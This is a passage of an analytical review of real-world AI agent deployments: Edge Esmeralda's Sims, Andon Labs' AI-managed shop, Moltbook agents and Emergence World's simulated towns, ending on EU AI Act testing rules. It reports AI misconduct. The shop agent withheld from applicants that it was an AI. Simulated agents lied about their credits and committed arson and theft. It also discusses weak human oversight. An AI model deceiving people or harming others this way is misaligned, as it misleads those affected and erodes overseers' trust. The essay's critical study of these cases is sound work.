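The public ledger recorded exactly $10,000 in allocations over the ten rounds, an average of $286 per proposal. The Sims backed the filament, a sauna, a fellowship, a trauma-imaging study, community gifting and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The community gifting may be the Gifting Games, a proposal on GainForest's site for residents to repay the people of Healdsburg for their generosity.

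Simocracy's *Bhutan AI Residency* (2026) describes the system with the slogan "Sims as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". Residents of the village wrote their Sims' values and could comment on proposals, but nobody had to approve the final allocation, and residents did not confirm it before it went into the ledger. The organisers admit this gap and say that higher-stakes decisions would need ways for people to authorise, correct and withdraw what their agents decide.

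The only evidence that the Sims represented their owners is two comments. One owner said that a Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another liked her Sim's snarky personality but corrected one of its votes. Owners could simply have been asked to rate the proposals before they saw their Sims' judgements, as a check. The 82 Sims also covered only about a third of the 239 agents, so even a perfectly faithful council would have left out most people with agents and everyone without one.

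The organisers raise another objection, which they credit to Law's earlier writing. Someone who takes part in a political decision reads other people's proposals, hears opposing arguments and may change their mind. A Sim can give that person a say in more decisions without their doing any of this. Making the Sim represent its owner better wouldn't answer the objection, because a perfectly faithful Sim would save them even more of the work.

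It's also unclear whether anyone received the money. The residents' guide promised that the village would fund proposals with real money, and Cosmos Institute says the agents funded them, but its account describes recorded decisions rather than payments. NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #25*, a newsletter about new kinds of communities, says none of the figures represents money paid out. It gives no source and mistakes the 82 Sims for 82 simulations, so its claim about payments may also be a misreading.

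### The predictions Edge City made

Before the village opened, Edge City published predictions "so we can be wrong in public". It planned to register its hypotheses in advance, survey residents at the start and end, and keep structured logs of what the agents did. The July report contains no survey results and does not revisit the predictions, but it includes some information relevant to each.

| Prediction | What the July report contains |
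|---|---|
| People with active agents will make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones | 147 accepted introductions, with no comparison between the two groups |
| Agents will form local conventions within the first week | A forum and a draft constitution, but no description of any conventions |
| Agents will start to bargain, and some will act against their principals' wishes | Short negotiations and invented claims, but no reported collusion or manipulation |
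| People will hand over logistics within days, but RSVPs and introductions slowly or never | Mostly practical questions at first, though agents were booking events from the first workshop |
| Agents will broaden participation in decisions more than they deepen it | 82 Sims, with no figure for how many people would have taken part without them |

The fourth prediction was at least partly wrong, since booking events proved easy to delegate. The organisers don't mention collusion, the subject of the third prediction, but that doesn't show that none occurred. Finding it would have required searching the records of more than 11,000 negotiations, and they don't say that anyone did. Edge City had promised an anonymised dataset and a formal report by September, with a section in the report on agents that drifted from prosocial behaviour, and a submitted paper by October. None of these appears to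 have come out by early October 2026. The organisers now describe the month as an initial field test.

### After the village closed

The village ended on 27 June. As a souvenir, residents could use a tool called Agent Village Wrapped, which turned memories from the month into a playful summary.

No published source describes what happened afterward to the agents, their memories or their credentials. The July report covers the month and plans for the next version. It cites field notes by Index and Vendrov, but neither set appears to be public. The workshop slides explained how residents could reset their agent or leave during the month, but not when the hosting would end or who would delete the data.

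They matter here because the data sat in several places. An agent's memory was in its own container on Railway and might include whatever its principal had imported from another chatbot. Index separately held profiles and intents, about twenty of which concerned grief, identity and similar subjects, and deleting the container would not delete them. Residents had created their own Telegram bots, so they could cancel the bots' tokens themselves. The EdgeOS and Index credentials came from the setup page, and a resident who simply went home may not have known they existed.

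## A shop with human employees: Andon Market

Andon Labs, the company behind Project Vend's vending machines, opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and made an agent called Luna the manager of the shop and its staff. The shop is a useful contrast with shorter deployments such as Edge Esmeralda, where residents used their agents for four weeks at most, because it has no announced end date and its subjects include employees.

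### A lease, a budget and a card

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and got the permits. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. It designed the brand and chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

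The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease. It's unclear whether this comes out of Luna's budget. If it does, the rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

The shop opened on 10 April, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish article based on *New York Times* reporting. Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop, gives the opening date as 1 April.

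### Hiring by phone

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some of them jobs after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Those students presumably knew the shop was an experiment, so Luna may have hired people who knew less about it than the applicants it rejected.

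Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. During one interview, an applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face and assumed the camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. It defended leaving this out of the job listing by saying that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

If having an AI manager would put off a good applicant, that is a reason to disclose it, because the applicant needs to know before spending time on an interview. The people Luna hired did find out, since they take their instructions from it on Slack, but someone it rejected after a short call may never have learned that software made the decision. That person could have a legal interest in knowing. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over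 forty sued a software company after more than a hundred rejections through its screening system. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, and the court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action.

Late disclosure also affects the evidence, because applicants who disliked the idea of an AI manager could drop out when they learned of it. Those who stayed were probably more tolerant than shop workers in general. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Andon Labs and its employees describe the company's AI managers as "kind, but sometimes dumb", but applicants who withdrew might have been less generous.

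### Who employs the staff

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company promised its workers guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, but added "For now." When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay.

Staff earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web. SFist reported in a 21 April headline that Luna was paying female employees less. Luna had hired only two or three people, too few to establish a pattern. But a gap of $2 an hour would cost a full-time employee about $4,000 a year, and guaranteeing their pay would not correct an unfair rate.

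Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing *Time*, reports that Andon Labs intervenes only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. This rule doesn't cover ordinary bad management, such as last-minute rota changes, which are neither illegal nor, by most people's standards, unethical, but can disrupt an employee's week. In practice, the team has intervened more often than the rule suggests. For example, when Luna scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, Luna changed the rota after discussing it with the team.

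### Candles, rotas and sales

Luna's early ordering was poor. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put most or all of them on sale. It kept ordering candles. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise varied from item to item. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes similar trouble at Andon Labs' Swedish café, where another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

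SFist (2026) reports that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule staff. The Next Web says that Luna lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. By May, scheduling errors had also closed the shop for several days. This may be partly because the agent had stopped using its scheduling tool and kept the rota in text files, according to Summify's machine-made summary of a podcast with the founders. The summary seems to refer to Luna, though it may mix up the shop and the café.

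Few sales results have been published. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had made consignment deals with local artists, but it gave no figures in that passage. Around the same time, in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it said it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had by then lost about $13,000, according to an undated bzh.life article that is consistent with other reports from late April. In mid-August, after four months, the shop had still not made a profit.

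Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day. Andon Market's home page lists opening hours totaling 56 a week, so keeping one employee in the shop at the reported wages costs another $176 to $192 a day. That leaves at most $77 of the $500 for everything else, including stock. The estimate was about right if Luna meant $500 left after paying for the goods, but far too low if it meant $500 in sales.

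In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

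### The dismissal

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which it believed was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The published accounts together give this sequence:

1. Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would bring dismissal.
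2. Over the following months, Luna lost track of the handbook. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.
3. Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. A staff member told Luna that it had already given warnings. After further prompting, Luna agreed to dismissal.
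6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The handbook's terms and the count of recorded late arrivals come from a summary of a Decoder article on TechFeed, a Japanese site. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* supplies the fourth and fifth steps, which many headlines left out. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the people behind the project seem to have led Luna to its decision.

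Those prompts were interventions, and without them the employee would probably have stayed. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna may have been slow because it forgot the rules or because it was lenient, as Andon Labs' vending agents were with their customers. The fourth step suggests some leniency, because Luna had the handbook again and still chose the milder penalty. But it didn't yet have the record of its earlier warnings, so forgetting them could also explain that choice.

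The wording of the question in the third step may also have prompted the answer. A language model, like a human manager, can guess what an employer thinks when asked whether someone is "still a good fit". Andon Labs could easily check this by giving the same records to fresh copies of the model and wording the question neutrally in half the runs.

The employee behaved badly in other ways, such as buying snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. But Luna had let 11 late arrivals go without recording them, so until researchers asked it to look up the handbook, an employee could reasonably conclude that the handbook no longer applied. An ordinary employer should give a clear final warning before enforcing the rule again, and Andon Labs had at least as strong a duty to do so because it knew its manager had a faulty memory. Ynet News reports that the employee received a formal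 warning before the decision, but does not say whether this was before or after Luna rediscovered the handbook.

Andon Labs also published a detailed account of the employee's conduct. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires, so colleagues and regular customers could easily identify the employee.

The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the case in an AI-generated entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), which classifies it as an incident because of financial harm to the store. But the shop was losing money long before the dismissal, and the person who lost a job is a more obvious candidate for harm.

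### Models, records and whether the shop is still open

Luna started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Next Web still named that model in August. TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8 instead, but it also dates the shop's opening to April 2025, a year too early, so its account is less reliable. Still, one of the founders told KTVU in April that they would switch to newer models as they came out, so the founders may have upgraded Luna without announcing it.

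The model matters for interpreting the dismissal. Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory" and does not know why. If the company changed the model or the scaffold during those months, the change might have caused the loss. A dated list of upgrades would help settle this, but the company doesn't appear to have published one.

The shop was still operating in mid-August, and Andon Labs does not appear to have announced its closure since. Apart from interviews, the public record consists mainly of the company's launch post of 9 April, its post about the dismissal, and Luna's writing on the shop's website. By comparison, Andon Labs' 2025 safety report on its vending machines gave total sales, the number of users, the models in use, and excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning. A similar report on Andon Market, with monthly sales and a log of every prompt from staff,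 would be more useful than further interviews.

### Who bears the risk

The founders argue that agents will run businesses anyway, so it's better to find their faults early. Key4biz's *Andon Market* quotes the company as writing that it doesn't want this future but would rather be there to monitor every interaction when it comes. In an interview collected by Buteau, Petersson says that such trials provide "valuable information before we make a wide deployment". He also thinks deployments inside AI companies are probably less realistic than simulations. The shop addresses that weakness by operating on a public street, with paid staff and strangers as customers.

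The company also has a commercial interest. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs it, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing, though he concedes that it may be an early example of how real businesses will work.

The objection is that Andon Labs and future users of agents get most of the information, while employees, applicants and customers put up with the faults. Guaranteed pay removes the worst risk, but it doesn't compensate for a chaotic rota or a public account of one's dismissal. A defender could fairly answer that plenty of shops have forgetful managers and that these jobs wouldn't otherwise exist. But unlike most companies with a bad manager, Andon Labs expects its manager to fail and plans to publish the results.

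I would weigh each finding by whether it needed employees at all.

Andon Labs would have seen the toilet seat covers and the inconsistent logos even with its own staff at the till, as in the vending shops. It needed real employees for believable findings about the hiring, the rota and the dismissal, because researchers are unlikely to arrive late for three-quarters of their shifts to test the manager's response. The case for employing people therefore rests on these findings, but they are also the ones for which the company has published the fewest details about its own part.

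Human review is the main protection the staff have, yet Andon Labs' profile also calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". A 2025 California bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, reflected the opposite view and would have required human oversight of promotions, discipline and firing (Fortune, 2025). The dismissal doesn't fully support either view, because people were involved throughout and moved a lenient agent towards the harsher outcome. Petersson worries about later models, which he says developers are training to be "more ruthless". Reviewers would have to restrain such a manager.

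### What an end date would have changed

With a fixed end date, applicants would have known how long the job would last and could have decided whether it was worth leaving other work for a few months under an experimental manager. The lease runs until 2029, but Andon Labs is not committed to keeping the shop open or Luna in charge until then.

A fixed end date would also have given the trial a clear result, because without one a loss can always be treated as an early difficulty. Luna forecast a profit within three months, or by about 10 July. If Andon Labs had made that the end of the trial, the shop would have missed its one target and the company would have had a natural date for publishing the accounts.

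A short run would have missed the most interesting evidence, though. The handbook's rule covered 30-day periods, so a four-week trial would have ended before Luna had much chance to forget it. Luna wrote that novelty brings people in only once, and a month of sales would have measured mostly novelty. A year-long trial with its end date announced at the start would have avoided both problems.

Staff who knew the closing date might leave early for other jobs, and an agent that knew the shop would close in December might stop reordering in November. Andon Labs could have kept the date from Luna but told the employees and the artists, whose unsold work would have to be returned.

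## Deployments with comparison conditions: Moltbook agents and Emergence World

Most field deployments have no comparison condition. A second shop with the same stock and a different manager would have shown how much of Andon Market's trouble came from Luna, but few teams can afford one. Two studies published in 2026 tried to include a comparison. Researchers at Columbia University put thirteen agents on the same social network in the same week and changed one part of the setup at a time. Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, ran five copies of a virtual town with different models.

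### Thirteen agents on a live forum

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while their human owners watch. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran their agents there on OpenClaw for a week. A scheduled job woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. In every session the agent followed the same checklist of answering replies, reading the feed, commenting on posts and writing its own post if it had something to add.

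The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve agents, four had a different personality file, four ran on a different model, and four had different operating rules. The team measured the length of each post or comment, the number of communities an agent posted in, and how often it hedged, disagreed or asked questions. Question frequency was the number of question marks divided by the number of sentences.

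Personality files had the largest effect. An agent called Explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, and one called Oracle averaged nine. But the team had written in Oracle's file that one precise sentence beats a paragraph and that it must never ask questions, and it asked none. This shows that agents can follow their instructions for a week among strangers. The result is weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that personality is "the dominant behavioral lever", because the team wrote extreme personalities and fairly mild operating rules. A ten-word limit on posts would presumably have made operating rules the dominant lever.

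### One agent in each cell

The experiment on operating rules had a two-by-two design. High-autonomy agents could post and join communities as they liked, while low-autonomy agents first had to ask themselves whether a post was necessary, accurate and safe. At each autonomy level, one agent kept its memory files and the other had them wiped before each session. The table gives each agent's question frequency.

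| | Full memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Maverick, 18.56% | Drifter, 5.05% |
| Low autonomy | Sentinel, 4.95% | Ghost, 5.33% |

Crossing two factors can show whether one changes the effect of the other. Here, the question rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with high autonomy among agents with memory, but 0.3 points lower among those without. The control agent's question rate was 7.81%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that autonomy combined with memory makes an agent more inquisitive.

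However, each cell held a single agent, so the finding is only that Maverick asked more questions than three other agents. Its 400 sessions give a good estimate of its habits, but they don't show how much a second agent with identical files would have differed. Path dependence is a reason to expect some difference. If a few early questions drew friendly replies and Maverick saved them to memory, it might have kept asking questions because of that lucky start.

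If the rules had no effect and one of the four agents became inquisitive by chance, it would be the one with autonomy and memory a quarter of the time. The other three outcomes would have been almost as easy to explain. For example, an agent without memory might ask more questions because it can't remember the answers. Adding four agents, for two per cell, would have made the comparison a modest test instead of an anecdote, because the chance that both Mavericks would be the two most inquisitive of the eight by luck is one in 28.

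The comparison with the control has a further problem, which is that the wake-up messages differed. The control received an instruction to engage according to its personality file, while the four agents in the table received one to follow their operating rules. All four disagreed with others less often than the control did, although their rules pulled in opposite directions. Wilson and colleagues credit the default rules file with making the control more assertive, but the wording of the wake-up message could explain the gap just as well. The figures of 18.56% and 7.81% therefore come from agents that differed in both their rules and their wake-up messages. Maverick and Drifter received the same message, so they make a cleaner comparison.

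It's also unclear how much the agents without memory forgot. OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent, and the paper doesn't mention clearing those sessions for Drifter and Ghost, so earlier conversations may still have been in their context even though their files were gone.

Ghost produced the oddest result. It was instructed to prefer short replies and to think carefully before joining new communities, yet it wrote the longest replies of the four and posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it posted so widely because an agent without memory doesn't form attachments to particular communities. But Drifter had no memory either, and it posted in only five. A difference in how often the two agents posted might help explain the gap, but the paper doesn't report the number of posts.

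The thirteen agents were also not fully separate. In one published exchange, the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent on GPT-5.4 discuss memory, so a change to one could have affected the other's results. The researchers restarted stalled sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Moltbook was the same for all the agents that week, which is the study's main strength.

### Five copies of a town

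Emergence AI's town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes ten resident agents with fixed roles, such as explorer and conflict mediator, and over 120 tools. Agents constantly lose energy and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on the winners. Agents can also pass laws with 70% approval, including laws that add or delete a resident.

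Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The runs lasted 15 days. The table combines the crimes and deaths from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, with the paper's figures on government. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
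| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 new constitutional articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | A few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes cast |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 new constitutional articles |

Raw crime counts favour towns that died early. The Gemini town's total is nearly four times the Grok town's, mainly because its agents lived longer. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and committed about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The Grok town had at most about 40 agent-days, so its rate was at least 4.6.

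A low crime count could also mean that the agents did very little. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of credits and found 18 messages in which a Claude agent claimed to be out of credits, and usually begged for one, while it still had some. The number of lies also depends on how many agent-days each town ran. The Claude town's 18 messages in 150 agent-days come to about one every eight agent-days, and the Grok town's four come to at least one every ten. One lie sent to five neighbours counts as five, so neither rate is precise.

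### What the simulation gains and gives up

All five towns started with the same roles, rules and credits, and the agents' memories were empty. The towns also received live New York weather, news and web pages. These live feeds expose the agents to events the researchers didn't write, but they make an exact rerun impossible because the news will have changed. Akkil and colleagues note that researchers can switch the feeds off.

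The towns had no human residents, so no person pushed, flattered or deceived the agents, which is how most of the trouble began in the newsroom shop and in *Agents of Chaos*. No one lost property either, because a burning building only closes for four hours.

The agents could tell that they were in an invented world. Their prompt calls it "an agent civilization", and the arson tool's description limits its use to when "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model might read that as an invitation to role-play. Other instructions reward conflict more directly. The prompt lists punching among the ways to restore an agent's influence, while also calling violence criminal, and the conflict mediator's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary. The 683 crimes Gemini committed under these instructions are therefore poor evidence of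 what it would do with a company's email account.

### Fifty agents and five histories

In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, says that the agents "behaved very differently based on their underlying model". The company is more careful in writing. Its report and the paper both say that they make no causal claims about the models, but the headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) omits this caution. The paper is inconsistent, though, because its definition of the crime measure says that a high count under identical rules makes the tendency to coerce "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions".

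Attributing the crimes to the model requires knowing how much two towns with the same model would differ. Comparing the ten agents within a town can't show this, because they react to one another. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, at 18:25 on the first day. Anchor hit back within the minute. Just over an hour later a third agent stole credits, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules.

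If towns like this had a 30% chance of a feud on the first day, and every feud eventually drew in all ten agents, then all ten would turn violent in 30% of runs. An analyst who treated the agents as independent, each with a 30% chance of turning violent, would calculate the probability as 0.3^10, or about six in a million, and conclude that something about the model must be responsible. The standard statistical correction for clustered data needs more than one cluster per condition. Although the study logged 70,489 actions by 50 agents, it has only five published observations for this question, one for each town.

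Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times". According to Akkil and colleagues, the numbers varied but the general outcome for each model stayed the same, and the published figures come from one representative run. They don't report the number of runs, the spread of results or how they chose the representative run.

Those missing runs could settle much of the question. Suppose each of the four single-model towns ran twice, and each model produced its own kind of outcome both times. The chance of such a perfect match by luck alone would be 1 in 105. With three runs each, it would be 1 in 15,400. These odds would be meaningful only if whoever sorted the outcomes didn't know which model produced them. In the study, the authors assigned the labels themselves and didn't always follow their own definitions. They labeled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which under their rubric requires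 an intact population, even though all ten agents had died. The rubric calls that "collapse", the label they gave the Grok town.

The model very probably mattered. Claude and Grok received the same roles, including the ones that encourage conflict, yet Claude committed no crimes in 15 days while Grok committed 183 in about four. Two models with similar tendencies would need a remarkable run of early luck to end up that far apart. But the size of the gap, the order of the other towns and the laws each town passed could all be different in another run.

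The towns also differed in more than their models' weights, because each agent's prompt named the model it was running on. The appendix identifies Grok as a version that doesn't reason before it acts. All four models were variants chosen for their lower cost, and Akkil and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the companies' best models.

In a simulation, researchers can test how much of an outcome came from the model and how much from early events. The platform stores the state of the town in a database, so Emergence AI could presumably restore the Grok town to a minute before the first punch and run it twenty times. If the agents started fighting in nearly every run, that punch was incidental. The company could also move Claude into the Gemini town after a week and see whether the arson stopped. No such tests appear in the paper.

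### The mixed town

The mixed town allows a comparison within a single run because it had several agents on each model. Of the three on Gemini, Flora committed 114 crimes, Mira 102 and Anchor three. Anchor acted less often, but Flora's crime rate per action was still 13 times Anchor's. All three had the same weights and the same neighbours, so role and personal history must account for much of the difference. Akkil and colleagues argue that violations follow the model and not the role, since the risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions on Claude and 3.6% on Grok, but those figures come from different towns, so the neighbours changed along with the model.

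The company's report gives a total of 352 crimes for this town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, with no explanation of the difference. The paper also gives both 28 and 56 as the number of fires Flora set.

Emergence AI's broadest conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is the behaviour of Kade, one of the two Claude agents there. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none. Nobody in the all-Claude town burned down a house, so Kade's counterpart there never faced the same provocation. The episode shows that a model's record among peaceful neighbours may not hold among violent ones, but retaliation against a single offender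 is weak evidence that Kade had absorbed the town's norms.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The company's own report explains this more simply than the paper does: seven of the ten residents had died, including Mira, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint.

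### Objections and replies

Few outside researchers appear to have examined the study in detail. The newsletter writer aigovernancelead gives the fullest list of objections in *Emergence World*, calling the study a real advance but pointing to the engineered incentives, the small populations, the role of chance and the lack of an independent audit. Live Science covered the study in September 2026 in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, with a headline that includes the question of whether the agents would do the same in the real world.

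Emergence AI doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. According to Live Science, the platform's makers consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. The paper concedes most of the specific criticisms, including the fixed population of ten, the single published run and the imperfect definitions of crime and governance. It presents the results as illustrations of what the platform can show.

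Nitta draws a firmer lesson in Verdict. He says no amount of safeguards within a model will keep such systems predictable, and calls for a separate safety layer based on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits). His company builds agent systems and promotes this approach, so it benefits if customers agree. The experiment didn't test this approach, because none of the five towns had the safety layer, and the runtime allowed punching, theft and arson in all of them. A sixth town with those tools blocked would have had no crimes by definition, but it could have shown whether the agents found other ways to harm one another.

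Emergence AI has promised to release the prompts, the settings and the logs of the representative runs. An outsider could use these to count the crimes again and perhaps reconcile the two totals for the mixed town, but would need the logs of the other runs to check whether the chosen ones were representative.

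## How the four stages are run

The deployments described so far lasted from one week to well over a year. The table compares them, leaving out Emergence World because its towns had no human residents.

| Deployment | Length | Agents | People exposed | Upgrades during the run | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month | 1 | Staff of one Anthropic office | None reported | Not stated |
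| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | 3 roles | Staff of offices in three cities | Two new models, new tools, procedures and agents | None announced |
| Newsroom shop | 3 weeks | 1, then 2 | Nearly 70 journalists | New model and a CEO agent after a week | Not stated |
| AI Village | Since April 2025 | 4, rising to 27 | Viewers, donors, people the agents emailed | Frequent changes of model and scaffold | For each goal only |
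| Agents of Chaos | 2 weeks | 6 | 20 testers and the agents' contacts | New OpenClaw version on 10 February | No closing date published |
| Edge Esmeralda | 4 weeks | 239 | The agents' principals and other residents | Imported context in week 2, residents' own additions | 27 June 2026 |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | 1 | Three employees by August, applicants, customers | None announced | None |
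| Moltbook agents | 1 week | 13 | Owners of other agents on the forum | None reported | Not stated |

Each team knows how many agents it ran, but none appears to have counted everyone those agents reached. Few deployments have a planned ending, and Edge Esmeralda's did only because the village was temporary.

### A seven-phase procedure

Most of these teams seem to have worked out their procedures as they went along. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), an October proposal from Harbin Institute of Technology, lays out a general one. It borrows the term "living lab" from a tradition of research in which the people who will use a technology help to design and test it in real settings. The unit of study is a "service episode", such as one business trip, with a record of who authorised what, what the agent promised and what actually happened. A study has seven phases:

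1. State the claim to test, a strong alternative to compare the agent with, and a result that would refute the claim.
2. Define the setting, including its rules, its starting state and any disturbances the agent won't know about in advance.
3. Decide what belongs to the system under test, and who or what will fill every other role.
4. Choose the factor to vary and hold the others fixed.
5. Record which parts of the setting are real, which are simulated, and what evidence the simulated parts rest on.
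6. Freeze the versions of everything and run the study.
7. Judge the results, work out what caused each failure, revise and repeat.

A real person, a replay of recorded behaviour, a script or another model can fill a human role. Wang and colleagues want researchers to declare when they replace a real person, because a stand-in that always cooperates makes the agent look more reliable than it is. If a conclusion depends on the stand-in, they would repeat the test with a different one.

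They also judge the outcome separately from whether the agent had the authority to produce it. In one example, two agents book the same trip at the same price. One gets the required approval for a non-refundable ticket, while the other buys it without approval and leaves an old reservation open. Both agents would get the same score if it were based only on the itinerary.

Five of the seven phases come before the agent starts work. None is devoted to upgrades or shutdown, though the proposal has rules for both. The travel and industrial examples are invented, and the researchers describe the method as untested in practice. The method is best treated as a reasoned checklist, and it is long for a small team with six agents and two weeks.

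### Setup: limits and a trial run

How tightly a team can limit its agents depends on its research question. A search for weaknesses, such as *Agents of Chaos*, needs looser limits than a trial of a shop, where a person can approve each purchase.

Spending limits ranged from $25 of model credit for each Edge Esmeralda agent to Luna's $100,000. A limit on each purchase or agent isn't enough when several agents draw on the same money. If $100 is left and two agents each check the balance before spending $70, they overspend by $40. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the system reserve the money before it sends an order, so that the second agent sees only $30.

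A trial run, like the emailed greetings in *Agents of Chaos*, should test whatever will be hardest to fix once people rely on the agents. At Edge Esmeralda, fifty dummy registrations the evening before the first workshop would probably have shown that the setup process couldn't handle a crowd.

### Consent and people outside the study

Edge City did more than most to inform its participants, but its agents could summarise messages from residents who hadn't joined. Andon Market's applicants and the strangers whom the Village's agents emailed had even less say in whether they were involved.

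Teams have protected people outside a deployment in several ways. Project Vend's staged wholesaler and the invented mailbox owner in *Agents of Chaos* protected strangers well but made the setting less realistic. AI Digest's later rule that staff must approve contact with outsiders still allows contact with real people, but it depends on staff reading each message properly, which gets harder as the number of agents grows.

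The published accounts appear to contain little about ethics review. Universities usually require it for research on people, but a company paying for its own trial may not have to do one. A review should cover outsiders as well as volunteers. For example, reviewers could ask whether every message states that an AI wrote it, whom the recipient can contact, and how quickly the team can stop the agent.

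### What Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already regulates some trials of this kind. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test high-risk AI systems on real people before putting them on the market. The definitions quoted in *Article 60a* describe this testing as temporary, conducted outside a laboratory or simulation, and intended to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act.

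The developer must register the test and have a testing plan that sets out the objectives, methods, places, people, period and monitoring. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, starts with a unique identification number for the test and the developer's contact details, and requires the entry to be kept up to date. Article 60 also requires a national authority's approval and limits a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

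Participants must give informed consent before they take part. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), an online copy of the consent rule, requires the developer to explain the test's aims, conditions and expected duration, and any likely inconvenience, before participants consent. Participants can withdraw at any time and ask the developer to delete their personal data.

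Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruiting and managing workers. The 2026 amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) adds products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, which include vehicles and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow testing. A state that allows it must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan and notify the European Commission before using the framework.

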